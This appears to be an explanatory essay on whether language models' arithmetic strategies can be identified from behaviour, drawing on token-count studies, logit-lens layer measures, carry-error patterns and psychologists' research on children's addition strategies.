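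Methods that examine a model's internals already depend on its behaviour for confirmation. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effect on a model's output the most important check on their interventions, partly because the way they intervene automatically produces some of the effects on internal features. If a circuit appeared to carry the one when adding but had no effect on the answer, it would be poor evidence that the model carries.

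The claim that only internal evidence can settle the matter is therefore too strong when the question is which strategy a model used. Behaviour can rule out a strategy if its predictions fail. Internal evidence can reveal a strategy nobody had thought to test, as it did for 36+59. The claim is more convincing when the question is where a model's explanations come from, because even a model that always describes its method correctly might only be repeating a description it learned.

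## Whether a language model has anything like a solution time

Siegler could check children's strategy reports against how long their answers took. That check doesn't work for a language model that answers a sum in one token, because every forward pass runs through the same layers. Once it has read the problem, a typical model does as much computation to produce the 4 in 2+2=4 as the 95 in 36+59=95.

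A language model's response time mostly depends on the hardware, the number of other users and the length of the text, so timing it with a clock doesn't help. Some systems are exceptions because they use "early exit", stopping partway through the layers once an answer looks settled, so they finish easy problems sooner. A model with recurrent depth could also repeat its layers more often on harder problems. Standard models do neither, so researchers need a substitute for solution time. The main candidates are the length of the chain of thought, the layer at which the answer becomes readable, the probability the model assigns to the answer, and its accuracy when it can't write out its reasoning.

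### The length of the chain of thought

A model runs through its layers for every token it writes, so a longer chain of thought takes more computation. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with the time people took on the same problems. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the study's correlation between length and human time within a task averaged 0.57 across the seven tasks, and that the correlation between the averages for whole tasks was 0.97.

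The 0.97 is based on only seven points, and some kinds of task take longer than others for anyone. The 0.57 is better evidence about individual problems, but a problem with more words takes people longer to read and may also give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) removed the effect of problem length. Arthur gave 120 people a total of 160 puzzles, each with the start and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance.

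In these puzzles, the number of words doesn't indicate which explanation is right or how hard it is to choose. After Arthur controlled for length, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model but was asked to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.33, but the difference was not statistically reliable. People and models also found the same puzzles hard. People were right 82.5% of the time on puzzles that R1 answered correctly and 47.8% on those it got wrong.

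The match does not extend to every task. In *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), Italian speakers judged which of two options was closer in meaning to a given word. Either the given word or both options were invented words such as "troganerio". Chen and colleagues compared how long people took with the number of reasoning tokens that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini used, across two experiments and two prompts. Only one of the eight correlations (0.28) was statistically significant. By chance alone, at least one of eight independent tests would reach significance about a third of the time.

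Each experiment had only 50 items, so it could easily have missed a correlation of 0.33, like R1's in Arthur's study, but probably not one of 0.57. The task may explain the difference. People chose by intuition and often disagreed, so a model may have had little to work out in writing. Token counts can therefore track human difficulty on some reasoning problems, but they aren't a general substitute for human solution times.

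### What token counts show about arithmetic

Hu and Wang gave 168 arithmetic problems to two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared the models' token counts with the solution times of 60 people. Half of the problems were written in digits and half in words. They made four comparisons: addition against subtraction, sums without a carry against sums with one, problems with two numbers against problems with three, and one-digit numbers against two-digit numbers. They also ran each model at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting meant to control how much it writes.

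The models wrote more on the harder kind of problem in 47 of 48 comparisons. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic, so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons made three times. For the same reason, the study cannot show that the match with people holds when effort changes. Hu and Wang say that finding the same match across settings would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length of the text, but they go on to treat the match as stable.

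People took reliably longer on sums with a carry when the problems were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more on digit problems with a carry. When Hu and Wang pooled the two models, the effect was weaker and fell just short of significance. They argue that a model that habitually writes at length would be unlikely to reproduce such a detailed human pattern.

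That is a reasonable reply to Vankov and colleagues (2026), who had suggested that models write long answers out of habit, citing the lengthy text that GPT-OSS-120B produced for 2+2. But the carry effect may occur simply because "6+9=15, carry the 1" takes more tokens to write than "3+2=5". If so, the extra length shows only that the model wrote out the carrying, which anyone could see by reading the text. A token count is more useful when a developer discloses the length of the reasoning but hides the text.

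A longer text does not always mean a harder problem. People often estimate to save effort, for example by treating a 20% tip on $61 as 20% of $60. *StreetMath* (Tseng, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gave small models 1,000 everyday problems of this kind and asked for approximate answers. The models usually worked out the exact answer anyway, and those that did approximate typically did so by rounding the exact answer afterwards, which adds a step. Qwen3-4B-Thinking chose good approximations 151 times, compared with 445 for the ordinary version of the model, and wrote 228 tokens on average, compared with 125. Some of the extra length is to be expected from a model trained to reason in writing, so it isn't a clean measure of how much text estimating adds.

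Training can also change how length relates to difficulty. Hu and Wang describe an earlier study of models that learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of other models. The imitating models still produced long chains of thought, but the average correlation between length and human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. Token counts could therefore be a weaker guide to difficulty for one model than for another, even if their solutions look similar.

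Token counts also can't measure a solution time for the original question about 36+59, because Claude 3.5 Haiku answered in one word and used no reasoning tokens. Asking it to reason first would produce tokens to count, but could change the model's strategy.

### The layer at which the answer becomes readable

When a model answers directly, researchers can track how the answer develops from layer to layer. A model normally converts only its final layer's activity into probabilities for the next token. A method called the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, to see what the model would answer if it stopped there.

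*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) used this method to define a "time to decision", measured in layers. It is the layer from which the model ranks the correct answer above a particular wrong one through to the final layer. Suppose a 30-layer model is completing a sentence about the capital of Illinois. If it ranks Chicago above Springfield up to layer 17 and Springfield above Chicago from layer 18 onwards, its time to decision is 18.

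The researchers tested 18 language models on tasks including capitals, animal categories and logical arguments. Decisions generally came later when a task had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago. Some mid-sized models favoured the tempting answer in their middle layers and then switched. The researchers also tested whether measures like this one helped predict people's accuracy, response times and other signs of effort, such as how often they pressed backspace. The layer measures often improved on predictions from the model's final probabilities alone. But many combinations of model, measure and task explained almost none of the variation between people's responses, and larger models were not consistently better.

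Reading times give some support to the idea that the order of a model's layers resembles the order of stages in human processing. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) found that predictions from early layers matched how long readers' eyes rested on a word. Predictions from later layers matched times from a slower task in which readers choose each next word. These findings are not evidence that each layer corresponds to a fixed amount of human time.

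*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compares how long people took to find the odd one out with how many layers VGGT, a 24-layer vision model, needed to settle on the right answer in the same task. People took about 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer. The correlation was 0.80, but it fell to 0.16 after the researchers accounted for the model's confidence.

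Those two correlations aren't directly comparable, because the 0.80 comes from averages over groups of trials, which hide much of the variation between individual trials, while the 0.16 appears to come from individual trials. Even so, a correlation as small as 0.16 suggests that the layer adds only a little information beyond the model's confidence. Researchers studying strategies need that extra information, because two strategies can leave a model equally confident.

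The layer measure can also mislead because it depends on the conversion. A model may have worked out the size of a sum and its last digit several layers before it represents "95" in a form that the logit lens can read. Hu and colleagues found similar results with the tuned lens, a version trained to read intermediate layers, but only some of their models had one. When a model never prefers the correct answer, their measure records the last layer. The average can therefore rise because the model made more mistakes, even if it reached correct answers no later.

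The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, so it is not a purely behavioural test like Siegler's. It is useful alongside the circuit tracing that revealed the estimate-plus-units method.

### Probability, and accuracy without written reasoning

The probability that a model assigns to its answer is easier to obtain where developers disclose it. It can differ even between sums that the model always gets right. If a model assigns the correct answer, 95, a probability of 0.99 for one sum and 0.70 for another, the second sum is in some sense harder for it.

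But some of the missing 0.30 may belong to words such as "The", which could begin a sentence giving the correct answer, so it need not reflect doubt about the arithmetic. Hu and colleagues tested models without the later training that turns them into assistants, partly because that training can shift probability towards tokens unrelated to the answer. Comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of a particular wrong one avoids some of this problem. The result still measures how strongly the model favours an answer, and the model could strongly favour 95 whether it carried, estimated or recalled the whole sum.

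Researchers can also prevent the model from writing out its reasoning and see which problems it still gets right. This is a little like giving people a deadline. To compare models with people, a researcher could find the problems that a model gets right about half the time without written reasoning and measure how long people need for them.

Such a figure would usefully summarise how much a model can do without writing, but it would be little evidence of how the model does it. A model can memorise the answer to a problem that takes a person several minutes. On easy sums, a capable model may score 100% whichever strategy it uses, so there would be no differences in score to explain. And a model that usually carries digits in writing may switch to another strategy when it isn't allowed to write, just as a person might guess under a tight deadline.

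Hu and Wang's results suggest that asking a model for low effort may change very little on arithmetic, so a researcher who wants to limit the reasoning without forbidding it would have to cut the text off. The result then depends on where the cut falls. Liu found that small models mostly copy the last number in their reasoning, so a cut just after the answer appears would measure copying, and a cut just before it would measure how well the model completes the last step.

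### Difficulty and strategy

All these measures can show that the same problems are hard for a model and a person, but not that the two use the same strategy. Dujmović (2026) made this objection to de Varda and colleagues, pointing out that a bird and a car both take longer to cover a longer distance but travel in very different ways. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a similarity in how much work problems take, not claiming that people and models follow the same steps.

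To identify a strategy, a researcher has to work out in advance which problems it should make harder. For example, 36+59 needs a carry, unlike 43+52. Both have the answer 95, so any difference in difficulty can't come from the size of the sum or from how readily the model writes "95".

| Strategy | Prediction for 36+59 compared with 43+52 |
|---|---|
| Carry method | Harder, because the tens digit depends on the carried 1 |
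| Estimate-plus-units method | About equally hard, unless 6+9 is harder to look up than 3+2 |
| Recalling the whole sum | Harder only if the model learned it less well, for instance because it was rarer in training |

If the model showed no sign of more difficulty with 36+59, over many pairs like this one, that would be evidence against the carry method. If it did have more difficulty, the carry might not be the reason, because 6+9 might be a harder pair of digits than 3+2. The researcher could check by asking for only the last digit of each sum, which doesn't require a carry. If 36+59 were harder only when the model had to give the whole answer, the carry would be a better explanation than the digits.

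A general correlation with human solution times cannot show which strategy a model used. People usually take longer on sums with larger numbers and carries. The same sums could be harder for a model because it carries, because its estimates are less precise for large numbers, or because large sums were rarer in its training data. Its solution times, if it had any, would resemble people's in each case.

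### Why human solution times are ambiguous too

Psychologists have the same difficulty even though they can measure time directly. After his 1987 study of averaged solution times, Siegler published *Hazards of mental chronometry* (1989), a paper on children's subtraction. Mental chronometry is the use of response times to infer mental processes. Its hazards are clearest in the problem-size effect, the finding that people take longer to add larger numbers.

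Children show this effect when they count, because larger numbers usually take more counts. Adults show it as well, though most say that they simply remember the answers to small sums. Psychologists who accept those reports have several explanations for why recall should take longer on larger sums:

- People practise small sums more, so they remember them better.
- Larger sums share their answers with more other sums, which interfere with recall.
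- Children make more mistakes when they count out larger sums, and so learn more wrong answers to them.

*Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) argues instead that adults solve the smallest sums by counting, so quickly that they mistake it for recall. Uittenhove and colleagues timed 90 adults on all 81 additions of two numbers from 1 to 9, six times each. A week later, the adults solved the sums again and reported how they had done so. The researchers collected these reports in a separate session because asking for them can change people's strategies, as Kirk and Ashcraft had found.

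They then selected 51 people who said they recalled nearly all the sums up to 10, and looked only at the sums each person reported recalling. The table shows how much their solution times rose for each increase of one in the sum.

| Sums up to 10 | Extra time per unit of the sum |
|---|---|
| Both numbers from 1 to 4, excluding doubles | 47 milliseconds |
| At least one number above 4, excluding doubles and sums with a 1 | None (−5 milliseconds, not reliably different from zero) |
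| Doubles, such as 3+3 | 8 milliseconds |
| A number from 5 to 9, plus 1 | 7 milliseconds |

The steep rise on the smallest sums is hard for the recall accounts to explain, because people have practised these sums most and the sums should suffer least from interference. Uittenhove and colleagues also found that the rise was 70 milliseconds per unit for people with lower working memory capacity and 29 for those with higher capacity. This fits a procedure with several steps, since a person who is slower at each step will fall further behind as the number of steps grows. The researchers suggest that the procedure works only with numbers up to 4 because people can hold about four items in attention at once.

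These results also show that strategy reports can pass a simple check against solution times and fail a more detailed one. The same 51 people took 907 milliseconds on average when they reported recalling the answer and 1,407 when they reported working it out, so their reports look accurate when judged by the averages. Only the pattern of times within the sums they said they recalled casts doubt on those reports.

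The detailed pattern is also open to dispute. Bagnoud, Dewi and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental changes in size effects for simple tie and non-tie addition problems*, tested children from first to fifth grade and a group of adults. When the researchers excluded doubles and problems with a 1, solution times did not rise across sums of 8, 9 and 10 in any age group. It might seem, then, that even first graders weren't counting to solve these problems.

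A child who uses the min strategy needs two counts for 6+2 and three for 5+3, an average of 2.5 for sums of 8. The average is 3 for sums of 9 and for sums of 10. Times should therefore barely change across these sums, even if the child solves every one by counting. The flat pattern rules out a rise with the size of the sum, but it doesn't rule out the min strategy.

More recent evidence favours recall. *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children* (Andras and Macizo, 2026) tested 61 first and sixth graders on one-digit additions. The problem-size effect disappeared for doubles by sixth grade, as expected if the children had memorised them. It remained for other sums in both age groups, which Andras and Macizo say does not fit the claim that very small sums and slightly larger ones involve different processes. They call the debate "heated", and one study of this size is unlikely to settle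 it.

Some of the disagreement may come from assuming that a person must either count or recall the answer. Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Prado and colleagues (2023) discuss a "horse race" in which counting and recall start together and the faster one supplies the answer. The same person could then answer 2+1 by counting and 6+3 by recall, and a fast answer would not show which process produced it.

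The rival theories are also hard to separate because their predictions are so similar. Counting predicts that time will rise with the sum or with the smaller number, depending on where people start. Two theories in which people search a memorised table predict that it will rise with the square of the sum or with the product of the two numbers. Across all the sums except doubles in Uittenhove and colleagues' experiment, the correlations with solution time were:

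| Predictor | Correlation with solution time |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two numbers | 0.83 |
| Square of the sum | 0.83 |
| Product of the two numbers | 0.86 |
| Smaller number | 0.87 |

A researcher who had tested only one of these theories could have reported an excellent fit. So could one who found that a model's token counts or layers rose with the size of a sum and concluded that the model was counting. The most useful problems are those for which the theories make different predictions. For example, 8+2 has a larger sum than 4+3, but counting up from the larger number takes fewer steps.

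## Whether errors reveal the procedure that produced them

A standard language model has no real solution time, but it makes mistakes, and anyone who can send it sums can collect them. The carry method and the estimate-plus-units method give the same answer when they work, so the best hope of telling them apart without examining the model's internals is to study the errors.

### Faulty procedures in children's subtraction

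Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, described a computer system designed to explain why a student made mistakes, instead of just marking them. It looked for "bugs", small faults in an otherwise correct procedure.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, set a demanding standard for saying that a student has a bug. The bug has to predict which problems the student will get wrong and also the digits of the wrong answers, over a whole test. Here are three subtraction bugs:

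| What the student does | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 52 − 17 = 45 | 35 |
| Turns a 0 into a 9 when borrowing, but takes nothing from the next column | 207 − 128 = 179 | 79 |
| Reuses the lower number's first digit wherever that number has run out | 7654 − 31 = 4323 | 7623 |

In Brown and VanLehn's theory, a student who has forgotten or never learned a step reaches an impasse and improvises a repair. One gap in knowledge can therefore produce several error patterns. For example, a student who can't borrow might get stuck taking 7 from 2 in 52 − 17. One such student might swap the digits, get 5, and answer 45. Another might count down from 2 until nothing is left, get 0, and answer 40. Others leave the column blank or give up.

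This would explain why bugs proved unstable. Brown and VanLehn expected some students to show one consistent bug on a test and a different one a few days later, and others to switch bugs partway through a test. They had only informal evidence at the time, but in a 1990 passage quoted in *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, VanLehn wrote that students "shift back and forth among bugs". Someone who looks for one fixed error pattern could therefore miss a stable procedure that the student repairs in different ways.

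The method also left a lot unexplained. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn recalls that the early studies found a surprisingly large variety of bugs. In 1980 the catalogue contained 89 bugs, and the theory could generate 22 of them. According to *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992), such diagnostic programs failed to diagnose about half of the children.

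A mistake that seems to point to one procedure can come from another. A child who says that 8×4 is 28 or 36 appears to have added one 4 too few or too many, but Siegler reports that children make the same kinds of mistake when they recall answers, as do adults under time pressure. In his account, a child who once got 28 by repeated addition also came to associate 8×4 with 28. The child may later recall 28 without adding anything, in which case the error reflects how the child used to solve the problem.

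Language models might pick up errors in a similar way. A model that learned some of its sums from text in which people had forgotten to carry could answer 85 to 36+59 from memory.

### Looking one digit ahead

Addition as taught in school starts with the rightmost digits, but a language model writes its answer from left to right. If it writes one digit per token, it has to produce the first digit of 147+255 before the other two. That digit is 4 rather than 3 because the ones add up to 12 and carry a 1 into the tens, which raises the tens from 9 to 10 and carries a 1 into the hundreds.

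Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models anticipate carries by looking only one digit ahead. To choose the hundreds digit of 147+255, a model would add 1+2=3 and then check whether the tens digits produce a carry. If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, no carry can reach the hundreds, and if they add up to 10 or more, one must. Here they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the ones digits, which the model ignores, and it has to guess. If it guesses that there is no carry, it begins its answer with 3 instead of 4.

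Baeumel and colleagues used five sets of 100 sums to test three models that write one digit per token. The table shows how often the first digit was right.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124=355 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Carry from the ones only | 236+125=361 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Carry from the tens only | 252+163=415 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
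| Tens digits make 9, with a carry from the ones | 246+155=401 | 77% | 94% | 68% |
| Tens digits make 9, with no carry | 256+142=398 | 71% | 80% | 75% |

The mistakes are concentrated in the last two rows. If one of these models said that it had added from right to left and carried, the last row would be strong evidence against that description, because 256+142 has no carries to forget. Baeumel and colleagues give 400 as an example of a wrong answer to that sum. Someone who adds from the right might well slip on 246+155, where one carry causes another. The example given for that sum is 391, which is less informative because a person who forgot to carry from the ones would get the same answer.

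On 5,000 ordinary sums of two numbers, Gemma-2-2B got the first digit right 92.2% of the time, Mistral-7B 94.0% and Gemma-2-9B 98.8%. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a one-digit lookahead, which has to guess when two digits total 9, should achieve 97.4%. Their calculation treats the 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. But 9 is the most common total, made by 10 of the 100 possible pairs, so the figure should be about 95%. Gemma-2-9B beat both figures, so the one-digit lookahead isn't a strict limit on what it can do.

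Adding more numbers allows larger carries, which are harder to anticipate. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so the model has to guess whenever the digits in the next column add up to a total ending in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues predict that accuracy on the first digit will fall to 92.8% for three numbers, 87.8% for four and 55.5% for ten. The three models' accuracy followed this decline closely, but was lower than predicted with eight or more numbers.

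The researchers also replaced the activity of neurons associated with the tens digit in Gemma-2-9B. While the model was solving sums such as 347+231=578, they substituted activity from a sum such as 347+482=829, where the tens produce a carry. The probability that the answer would begin with 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. Gemma therefore does use something like a carry, but it does so when choosing the hundreds digit, before it has written the tens or ones.

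Llama-3-8B writes three digits as a single token, and it got the first digit right at least 99% of the time on all five sets. When Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers, it had to write the first half of the answer before the second, and the same weakness appeared where the halves met.

A model using a one-digit lookahead should make no mistakes on 36+59. When it chooses the tens digit, it also considers the ones digits, which are all it needs to determine the carry.

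### A carry estimate with noise in it

The one-digit rule can't be exactly right even for the models that seem to follow it. When the tens digits add up to 9, a model that ignored the ones digits would carry equally often whether or not a carry was needed, so its accuracies in the last two rows of the table would add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral-7B, 174% for Gemma-2-9B and 143% for Gemma-2-2B, so some information about the ones digits must affect the first digit of the answer.

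*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, in which each column counts for a tenth as much as the column to its left. In 147+255, the exact value of the carry into the hundreds column is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, which the model rounds down to 1. If noise pushes the estimate below 1, the model misses the carry. When Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, its mistakes were most common where the exact value was close to a whole number, and the best-fitting noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05.

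The sums 147+255 and 141+261 could help separate the two accounts. Both equal 402 and have a carry value of 1.02. With noise of 0.05, a model would miss the carry about 34% of the time on each. With a one-digit lookahead, it would miss it half the time on the first sum but never on the second, because 4+6=10 guarantees a carry.

Baeumel and colleagues' results favour the lookahead on this point. Their models were almost always right when the carry came directly from the tens, even though some of those sums were probably as borderline as 141+261. These models may therefore rely heavily on the next column and only slightly on the one after it.

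Larger models also make borderline mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors involved carrying from a column that added up to 9 or failing to carry from one that added up to 10. For several models, these errors occurred roughly independently. A model that gets each borderline carry wrong 2% of the time would therefore get 15 of them right about 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵).

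Brown and VanLehn would probably call such mistakes slips rather than bugs, since the models usually get the same kind of column right. Slips can still be evidence about a procedure if they occur where that procedure is most likely to fail. But some of the models Bie and colleagues tested can reason in hidden text even when asked for just the answer, so some of the slips may not come from direct answers.

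### Mistakes that would separate carrying from estimating

The same approach gives a test for two-digit sums. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements from a model.

Suppose a model uses the carry method but sometimes forgets the carry. When it forgets on 36+59, it answers 85, which is ten too low. It can't make that mistake on 43+52, which needs no carry.

Suppose the model uses the estimate-plus-units method and always gets the last digit right. For 36+59, an estimate below 90 produces the answer 85, and one above 100 produces 105. If the estimates follow a normal distribution centred on 95 with a standard deviation of 4, then 90 and 100 are each 1.25 standard deviations from the centre, so about 10.6% of answers will be ten too low and 10.6% ten too high. The error rates are the same for 43+52, because the method doesn't involve carrying.

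A model that carries could also make the opposite slip and carry a 1 that isn't there:

| Cause of the mistake | Wrong answers to 36+59 | Wrong answers to 43+52 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten carry | 85 | None |
| Unneeded carry | None | 105 |
| Estimate off by more than 5 | 85 or 105 | 85 or 105 |

A model that made both carrying slips would give some answers that are too low and some that are too high, so finding both kinds of error isn't enough to show which procedure it used. The most useful mistakes are 105 for 36+59 and 85 for 43+52, which neither slip can explain. A noisy carry would also produce mistakes in both directions, but mainly when the ones digits add up to 9 or 10, as in 43+56 and 36+54. Mistakes from a poor estimate should occur whatever the ones digits add up to.

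The size of the estimation error is a guess, and the predicted number of mistakes depends heavily on it. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 4, only 0.6% of answers would be wrong in each direction. The estimates could also be centred away from the correct answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate for 36+59 was near 92, which is closer to 85 than to 105, so it might make more low mistakes than high ones on that sum without ever dropping a carry. A researcher would need to average over many sums and collect enough mistakes that an imbalance was unlikely to be chance.

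### Mistakes that have other causes

Some of a model's mistakes depend on how its text is divided into tokens. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes a model that, on sums where the lengths of the numbers didn't match, always got the first three digits of the answer right and the fourth wrong. These errors had little to do with the number of carries. Singh and Strouse see this regularity as a sign that the model follows some algorithm, rather than loosely matching the problem to similar ones in its training data. But the pattern doesn't identify the algorithm, and school arithmetic doesn't treat the fourth digit differently from the others.

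In Bie and colleagues' tests, most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were misalignments, in which a model adds as if one number had shifted sideways. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models, which seem to treat each digit as a separate token, usually shifted it by one. A child who misaligns the columns on paper could give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

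A model might also follow a sound procedure but use the wrong digit. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes many mistakes to imprecise attention when a problem contains many similar tokens, including on some tasks where the prompt supplies the algorithm. Long sums contain many similar tokens, so errors in them may reveal more about the model's attention than about its method of adding.

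A pattern found in addition may not hold for other operations. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems. Wen and colleagues' noisy-carry model fitted Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit multiplications worse than a flat line did, although Qwen's accuracy fell as problems needed more carrying.

Bolton and colleagues instead found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. If the correct digit was 4, for example, the wrong digit was usually 0, 2, 6 or 8. Similarly sized Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern. Qwen could be representing whether a digit is odd or even separately from its exact value, perhaps using something like the circle of period 2 that researchers have found in other models. This remains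 a hypothesis because Bolton and colleagues examined only the model's answers. A researcher who checked only for human bugs would probably have missed the pattern.

### Getting evidence from a model that rarely makes mistakes

Capable models make few mistakes on sums like 36+59, so there may be no error pattern to study. Harder problems would produce more errors, but a model may use a different method on them, and long numbers introduce errors of alignment and attention. It is safer to keep the numbers the same length and change only what makes the problem harder for some strategies than for others. For instance, to test for a one-digit lookahead, a researcher could use more three-digit sums in which the tens digits add up to 9. The results might still not apply to two-digit sums like 36+59.

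Another remedy is to look at the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers when it answers correctly. The sums 26+39 and 23+42 suit this better than the earlier pair. Both equal 65, so the answers ten too low and ten too high, 55 and 75, also have two digits. A model that tends to drop carries should give 55 a higher probability on 26+39 than on 23+42. A model that estimates should give some probability to both 55 and 75 on both sums. If the model writes one digit per token, the researcher can compare the probabilities of 5 and 7 as the first digit.

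The probabilities a model gives to wrong answers provide some evidence on every sum, even if the model always gets it right. But on 26+39, a model might give 55 some probability because it shares a digit with the correct answer, 65, or because the training data includes mistakes by people who forgot to carry. Comparing this sum with 23+42, which has the same answer but needs no carrying, controls for the first explanation but not the second, because people would make that mistake only on 26+39. The probabilities also cover only the model's final answers, so they don't show how much an internal estimate varies.

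### Correct digits behind wrong answers

A model can produce a wrong answer even though its internal activity contains information about the right one. Researchers look for such information with probes, small programs trained to read a particular fact from that activity. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B's activity just before it answered three-digit sums, half of which it got wrong. Some probes identified the correct first digit more than 90% of the time. Others predicted whether the model's first digit would be right, also with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

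A probe might identify the correct answer by reading the two numbers and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because probes could read the numbers by the fifth layer but could identify the correct answer only much later. They suggest that the model's activity contains partial, noisy information about the answer, which the probe cleans up. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has the right answer but fails to write it.

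If they are right, the model may carry out most of the steps correctly and go wrong only when it turns the result into a digit. Its wrong digits would then be better evidence about that last step than about the earlier ones.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) addresses the separate question of why models don't correct such mistakes. It studies how four small models judge worked solutions that contain errors. The models do most of this checking in their middle layers, before later layers have finished computing the answer. The check relies heavily on whether the numbers in the solution match. A solution that says "5+8=16" and then concludes that Jane has 16 apples could pass, because it repeats the wrong number. When the researchers fed activity from later layers back into earlier ones, the models became much better at detecting errors.

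Probes can help a model correct itself, but so far the gains are small. Sun and colleagues used them to flag suspicious steps in written solutions and asked the model to redo those steps. This fixed up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct ones wrong.

Wen and colleagues used probes to find out which part of the addition goes wrong. They trained one probe to read the sum of the digits in a column and another to read the carry into it, then combined the two to correct Qwen3-4B's answers. This got 86.7% of digits right. Using the true column sum instead of the first probe's reading raised accuracy to 90.5%, and using the true carry instead of the second probe's reading raised it to 96.0%. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from the carry, as expected from where the model made mistakes.

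## Whether a model uses one strategy at a time

The predictions about errors hold only if a model adds every sum the same way. If it carried digits on some sums and estimated others, its mistakes overall would fit neither prediction. Children mix strategies like this, and psychologists have theories of how they do it and tests to detect it. Language models are more complicated because they can also run several procedures at once on a single sum.

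### Overlapping waves

In 1996, Siegler proposed that children's strategies behave like overlapping waves. At any time, a child knows several strategies and uses each of them on some problems. With experience, the child uses a new strategy more often, and then less often as a better one takes over. Developmental psychologists had traditionally described children as moving through stages, with one way of thinking at each age. According to Science News' *Learning in Waves*, Siegler argues that this pattern disappears when researchers watch children closely as they learn.

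*Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* describes a study in which five-year-olds used eight strategies to solve small additions. Every child used more than one, and a child sometimes changed strategy when the same problem came up again. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found nine strategies among third and fifth graders solving sums such as 34+68, and the fifth graders tended to use more of them than the third graders.

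Other researchers have fitted statistical models to the waves. *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) reports that the strategies of 98 children, recorded weekly for eight weeks, followed Siegler's pattern. In *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*, De Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019) studied 66 children who predicted which way the last gear in a chain would turn. Their strategies ranged from tracing the motion gear by gear to using more abstract rules. The children generally moved towards faster and more accurate strategies, but they also slipped back and occasionally skipped a stage.

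The statistical model used in the gear study places all the strategies on one scale from less to more advanced. That works for counting and recall, but it would work less well for a language model if its strategies had no natural order. For example, neither carrying nor estimating is obviously a more advanced form of the other.

### How a child might choose a strategy

Siegler and Jeff Shrager built a computer simulation in 1984 to explain how children choose. In a later version, Siegler gave it three ways to add: counting from one, the min strategy and recall. It works as follows:

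1. **Rate each strategy.** The simulation records how fast and accurate a strategy has been, both on this problem and on all problems, and combines these records into a strength. A newly discovered strategy gets a temporary bonus, so that the simulation will try it.
2. **Choose in proportion to strength.** If the three strengths are 5, 3 and 2, the simulation chooses the strategies 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.
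3. **Carry out the strategy.** If it is a counting strategy, the simulation counts and gives the answer. If it is recall, the simulation picks one of the answers it associates with the problem, again in proportion to strength. In Siegler's example, 3 has 0.80 of the total association with 2+1, so the simulation picks 3 on 80% of attempts.
4. **Check confidence.** The simulation states a recalled answer only if its association with the problem is stronger than a threshold, the confidence criterion. Otherwise it returns to step 2 and chooses again.
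5. **Learn from the result.** It strengthens the link between the problem and the answer it gave, and updates the strategy's record.

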